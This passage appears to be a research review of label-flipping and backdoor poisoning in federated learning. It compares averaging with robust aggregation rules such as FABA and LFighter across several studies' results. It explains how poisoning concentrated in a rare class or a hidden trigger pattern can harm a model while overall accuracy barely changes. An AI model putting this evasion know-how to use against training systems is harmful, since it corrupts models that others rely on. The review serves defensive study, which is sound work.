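In a second experiment with the two-layer network, Peng and colleagues made the split of data across workers more uneven by lowering the Dirichlet parameter β from 5 to 0.01. They also varied the strength of the attack by having the poisoned worker flip each label with a probability p between 0 and 1. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for the smallest and largest values of p.

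| β | p | Averaging | Clipping | FABA | LFighter | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 94.4 | 93.6 | 93.9 | 93.6 | 94.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 94.2 | 94.0 | 94.1 | 94.3 | 92.7 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 94.1 | 92.5 | 94.0 | 91.7 | 91.3 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 83.3 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 94.5 | 80.5 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 94.7 | 93.2 | 89.8 | 86.2 | 87.6 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 85.7 | 89.5 | 93.8 | 93.7 | 81.1 |
| 0.03 | 0 | 94.3 | 93.0 | 86.3 | 85.2 | 85.2 |
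| 0.03 | 1 | 83.1 | 81.5 | 74.4 | 94.0 | 75.1 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 94.6 | 91.6 | 86.8 | 86.8 | 80.1 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 85.1 | 82.8 | 77.3 | 81.6 | 72.6 |

Averaging was the most accurate rule in 21 of the 36 combinations of p and β tested. It was most accurate at one of the six values of p when β = 5, at two when β = 1, and at one more with each further decrease in β, reaching all six at β = 0.01. The theory implies this trend, since uneven data raise ξ and fewer false labels generally lower A.

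Many of these wins are tiny. In 16 of the 36 combinations, averaging and the best robust rule were within one percentage point of each other. The results give a single accuracy for each combination. With 10,000 test images and an accuracy of 94%, sampling error alone is about a quarter of a percentage point.

With β = 0.01 and every label flipped, averaging reached 85.1% accuracy and trimmed mean 72.6%, a lead of 12.5 points. The lead was 14.5 points with no labels flipped, so it did not come from resistance to poisoning. Flipping the labels lowered averaging's accuracy by 9.5 points, slightly more than it lowered any other rule's. Averaging was still more accurate because the robust rules had already lost so much accuracy on correctly labelled data. That agrees with their error floor, ρ²ξ², which depends on how much the honest workers' data differ and not on how bad the false labels are.

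The result reverses at β = 0.1, where the data are far from even because most workers hold mainly a few digits. With every label flipped, averaging fell to 83.3%, while FABA reached 94.3% and LFighter 94.5%. The theorems allow this result, since they only set an upper limit on each rule's error, but it contradicts a general claim that averaging is more robust on uneven data.

FABA's results at β = 0.1 also show that a stronger attack can do less harm. Its accuracy fell from 94.0% with no false labels to 90.0% at p = 0.6, then rose to 94.3% at p = 0.8. FABA always discards one of the ten messages. By the earlier calculation, it is certain to discard the poisoned one only if the poisoned gradient is more than 1.25 times as far from the honest average as the farthest honest gradient. A worker with a moderate share of false labels probably stayed below that distance, so FABA discarded honest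 messages instead. At β = 0.05, FABA was four points more accurate with all of the poisoned worker's labels flipped than with none.

With all labels flipped, the best robust rule beat averaging by 8 to 11 points at β = 0.1, 0.05 and 0.03, whereas averaging never beat the next-best rule by more than 4.8 points. But an operator has to choose a rule without knowing β or p, and no single robust rule was reliable. Averaging's lowest accuracy anywhere in the experiment was 83.1%, compared with 81.5% for clipping, 78.6% for LFighter, 74.4% for FABA and 72.6% for trimmed mean.

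### How LFighter works

Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2022), in *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning*, designed LFighter for attackers who relabel one source class as one target class. The server does the following in each round:

1. It looks only at the gradients of the network's last layer, which has a separate block of parameters for each class.
2. For each class, it adds up the lengths of all the workers' blocks. The two classes with the largest totals are the suspected source and target.
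3. It sorts the workers into two clusters according to their gradients in those two blocks.
4. It gives each cluster a score, which is the cluster's share of the workers multiplied by how widely its members' gradients spread in direction. It discards the cluster with the lower score and averages the remaining messages.

Honest and poisoned workers agree about the other classes, so the gradients for those classes shrink as the model learns. In the source and target blocks, the two groups' gradients still point in opposite directions. The low score identifies a small cluster of nearly identical messages, because attackers who share a goal tend to send more similar messages than honest workers do.

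Comparing only two blocks of an update, rather than all of it, matters most in large models. Jebreel and colleagues had one worker train a network of 11 million parameters twice, once with correct labels and once with cats relabelled as dogs. The two complete updates differed in direction by 0.41 degrees, but their cat and dog blocks differed by 115 degrees. A rule such as FABA, which compares complete messages, could easily miss the 0.41-degree difference. The models in the grid above have far fewer parameters, so FABA's results there may not carry over to larger networks.

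LFighter's scoring has a weakness when there are few workers. It measures a cluster's spread by taking each member's largest angle to any other member and averaging those angles. A cluster with only one worker has a spread of zero and therefore the lowest possible score, so the server discards that worker whether it is poisoned or honest. This may explain the results at β = 0.03, where LFighter stayed between 83% and 85% for every p up to 0.8 and then rose to 94.0% at p = 1. The gap of about ten points is roughly what a model would lose if it could not recognize one digit, which might happen if LFighter kept discarding an honest worker that held most of that digit's images.

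When each worker has data from only one class, Jebreel and colleagues switch to HDBSCAN, a clustering method that finds as many groups of similar workers as the data contain. If two groups have the same dominant class, the server discards the smaller one, along with any worker that fits into no group. They tested this with 100 workers, each holding images of one MNIST digit, where some of the ten workers with 7s relabelled them as 1s. LFighter protected the model at every attacker ratio up to 50%.

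Their measure of stability is the standard deviation of the accuracy on 7s during training divided by its mean, so a lower value means more stable accuracy. At an attacker ratio of 30%, it was 0.26 for LFighter, 0.53 for averaging and 2.28 for trimmed mean. Averaging was thus much more stable than trimmed mean on very uneven data, as the results of Peng and colleagues would suggest, but LFighter, which was designed to defend against label flipping, was more stable than both.

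The two studies reach different conclusions about LFighter largely because they use different numbers of workers per class. LFighter can compare an attacker's message with those of honest workers who hold the same digit when there are about ten workers per digit, but not when there is only one. HDBSCAN needs at least two similar workers to form a group, so the procedure for extreme data would probably treat all ten workers as outliers and discard them.

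Jebreel and colleagues also tested a recurrent network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. They divided the reviews evenly among 20 workers, and the attackers relabelled positive reviews as negative. At an attacker ratio of 40%, the same measure of instability was 0.35 for averaging, 0.27 for trimmed mean and 0.09 for LFighter. Averaging's poor result is expected here, because an even split makes ξ small.

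### When the poisoned worker holds most of a class

When each worker holds one digit, even a perfect defence produces a model that cannot recognise the poisoned worker's digit. Each digit makes up between 8.9% (for 5) and 11.4% (for 1) of the MNIST test images, so the highest possible accuracy is between 88.6% and 91.1%, depending on which digit is lost. The baseline learns from all ten workers, so it has no such limit. Part of the gap between the baseline and every aggregator in this split is therefore due to the lost digit rather than the aggregator.

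The same problem affects the runs with more poisoned workers. When Peng and colleagues raised the number to two and three, averaging was still generally the best rule with one class per worker, and all the rules became less accurate. They say the decline agrees with their theorems. But each poisoned worker removes one digit, which limits accuracy to roughly 80% with two poisoned workers and 70% with three, so much of the decline would have happened even with an error floor of zero.

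This split is also unusually favourable to averaging. Suppose the poisoned worker holds all the 3s and labels them as 6s. No honest worker has any 3s, so nothing in the honest data contradicts the false labels. The model can learn to label 3s as 6s and still recognise real 6s and the other eight honest digits. But a rule that discards an honest worker loses a digit that the honest objective includes. Measuring accuracy only on the nine honest digits would show how well each rule meets that objective. Giving every digit to at least two workers would test something closer to a real attack, in which honest and false labels conflict.

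The experiment with varying β appears to come closer to this. At β = 0.01 and p = 0.6, averaging reached 93.6%, which is possible only if the model recognises all ten digits. If the poisoned worker had held every image of some digit, 60% of those images would have carried the false label, and the model would probably have learned that label. Honest workers must therefore have held enough correct examples of each digit. If the split was the same for every value of p, the fall to 85.1% at p = 1 reflects harm from false labels and not just missing data.

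The fall in accuracy was also sudden. With averaging, accuracy dropped by only one point as p rose from 0 to 0.6, then by another 8.5 as p rose from 0.6 to 1. Accuracy has a threshold, unlike the error floor δ²A², because a model's answer changes only when the false label becomes more probable than the true one.

### Overall accuracy and harm to one class

The clearest evidence of this threshold comes from *Federated Art Chase* (Perifanis and Pavlidis, October 2026), which started with an image network that already classified simple sketches with 97.5% accuracy. Ten workers then continued training only its last layer by federated averaging, which amounts to softmax regression on fixed features. The poisoned workers relabelled all their circles as donuts.

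| Poisoned workers | Their share of all training sketches | Share of circles relabelled | Circles classified as donuts | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0.6% | 97.6% |
| 1 | 9.8% | 2.2% | 0.6% | 97.6% |
| 5 | 50.1% | 21.4% | 0.6% | 97.7% |
| 3 | 34.3% | 64.3% | 12.6% | 96.5% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 97.8% | 87.9% |

Poisoning five workers did no measurable harm, but poisoning three did, because those three happened to hold most of the circles. The share of poisoned workers, δ, is therefore a poor guide to the damage when classes are unevenly distributed across workers. Perifanis and Pavlidis explain that averaging roughly minimises the loss on all workers' pooled data, and labelling circles as donuts gives a lower loss only once most of the pooled circles carry that label.

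Only 12.6% of the test circles changed to donuts, although 64.3% of circles had been relabelled and a simple majority would have changed nearly all of them. One reason is that training stopped after 50 rounds, when the share was still rising. The model could also recognise circles well at the start, and 403 of the 500 test circles had been in its original training data, which may have made them harder to flip. When the server checked updates against 1,000 trusted sketches, the share fell to 0.8%.

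Overall accuracy shows little of this harm. With three poisoned workers, the model classified about one circle in eight as a donut, but overall accuracy fell by only 1.1 points. With all ten poisoned, it got almost every circle wrong and still classified 87.9% of all sketches correctly. A backdoor attack in the same study was even harder to notice. The poisoned workers added a small white pattern to some sketches and relabelled them as donuts. Altering 6.8% of all the training sketches this way made the model classify 21.9% of other sketches as donuts when the pattern was present, while accuracy on ordinary sketches fell by 0.3 points. The attack needs no majority, because no honest worker has correctly labelled sketches with the pattern. A semantic backdoor, which needs only false labels, could also benefit from a lack of correctly labelled counterexamples.

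In an earlier experiment with averaging, Tolpegin and colleagues found that label poisoning did harm even when well under half of the workers were malicious. They divided CIFAR-10 evenly among 50 workers, so the share of dog images relabelled as cats equalled the share of malicious workers.

| Malicious workers | Loss in the share of dogs recognised, in points |
|---|---|
| 4% | 3.2 |
| 10% | 7.9 |
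| 20% | 25.4 |
| 30% | 49.5 |
| 40% | 69.2 |

One difference is that their server used only five randomly chosen workers in each round. With 30% of all workers malicious, about 15% of rounds have a malicious majority. The choice of workers in the last round had a strong effect. The final model recognised 57.5% of dogs in runs where that round included at least one malicious worker, and 73.1% in runs where it included none. The model's predictions were also less certain to begin with, since it classified only about 78% of images correctly without an attack. Fewer false labels may be enough to change an uncertain prediction.

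Tolpegin and colleagues found that the attack can do as much damage to classes the model rarely confuses as to classes it often confuses. Their clean model mistook 200 dogs for cats and only 16 airplanes for birds. With 40% of workers malicious, relabelling airplanes as birds lowered airplane recognition by 73 points, slightly more than the attack on dogs lowered dog recognition. The attack barely affected other classes. With 10% of workers malicious, changes in the eight classes other than dogs and cats added up to 0.17 points. In a task with 100 equally common classes, an attack that affected only one class could wipe out recognition of that class and reduce overall accuracy by at most one point.

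Shah and Ghosh argue that, for image generators, the harm from poisoned labels grows faster than the evidence of it. Suppose a share s of the images that a generator learns to associate with the label "2" are really 3s. They prove that, for small s, the generated 2s become more like 3s in proportion to s, while their divergence from real 2s grows only with s². An operator who compares the generated 2s with real ones might therefore notice little until the harm is large.

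The measurements do not support this prediction very well. On handwritten characters, the estimated divergence from the true class jumped from 0.4 without an attack to 39.9 at s = 0.09, then fell to 30.9 at s = 0.23. The resemblance to the wrong class had not increased at s = 0.09. Here the warning sign appeared before the damage, the reverse of what was predicted. However, some of the jump may reflect differences between separately trained generators.

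Some systems combine complete models instead of gradients, so their results are little evidence about averaging gradients. In *BRFID* (Muallem, Kausar and colleagues, 2026), three workers each trained a model of 100 decision trees to detect attacks on computer networks. One worker flipped 60% of its labels, which lowered its own model's accuracy from 99.96% to 84.33%. The combined model stayed at 99.96% because the 200 honest trees outvoted the 100 poisoned ones. When workers train a single shared model by averaging gradients, there are no separate honest models to outvote a poisoned one.

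### Poisoning at production scale

Peng and colleagues' experiments use a higher share of poisoned workers than a large deployed system is likely to face. *Back to the Drawing Board* studied such systems and also found that plain averaging held up well. Peng and colleagues point out that fewer than 0.1% of the workers in that study were poisoned and that it included no theoretical analysis.

This result fits the theory. At δ = 0.001, averaging's error floor is one millionth of A², ten thousand times lower than when one worker in ten is poisoned. If a server contacts 100 random workers per round, about nine rounds in ten include no poisoned worker. A model can also recover between attacks. When Tolpegin and colleagues let malicious workers take part only in the first 75 of 200 rounds, the final model recognised the attacked class about as well as one trained without poisoning. Attacks late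 in training did more lasting harm because the model had less time to recover.

A small share of all workers can hold a large share of a rare class. For example, a spam filter might train on a million phones, 1,000 of them poisoned, with one class of spam appearing on only 1,500 phones, in similar amounts on each. If those 1,500 include all the poisoned phones, the poisoned phones hold two thirds of the examples of that class. Given the result for circles and donuts, that may be enough to change the model's answers for this class, although δ is only 0.1%. The filter's overall accuracy would hardly change.

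The experiments also rely heavily on easy images. Nguyen and colleagues warn that MNIST can make methods look more widely applicable than they are, because images of the same digit look alike and different digits are easy to tell apart. The grid of β and p uses only MNIST. On CIFAR-10, Peng and colleagues tested only the three basic splits, so their results don't show the point at which averaging overtakes the robust rules on harder images. That point could also depend on the number of workers. In their experiments a single worker often holds most of the images of a digit, so discarding that worker removes most of the examples of that digit from training. In a large system many workers usually hold each common class, so a robust rule can discard a few of them without losing the class.
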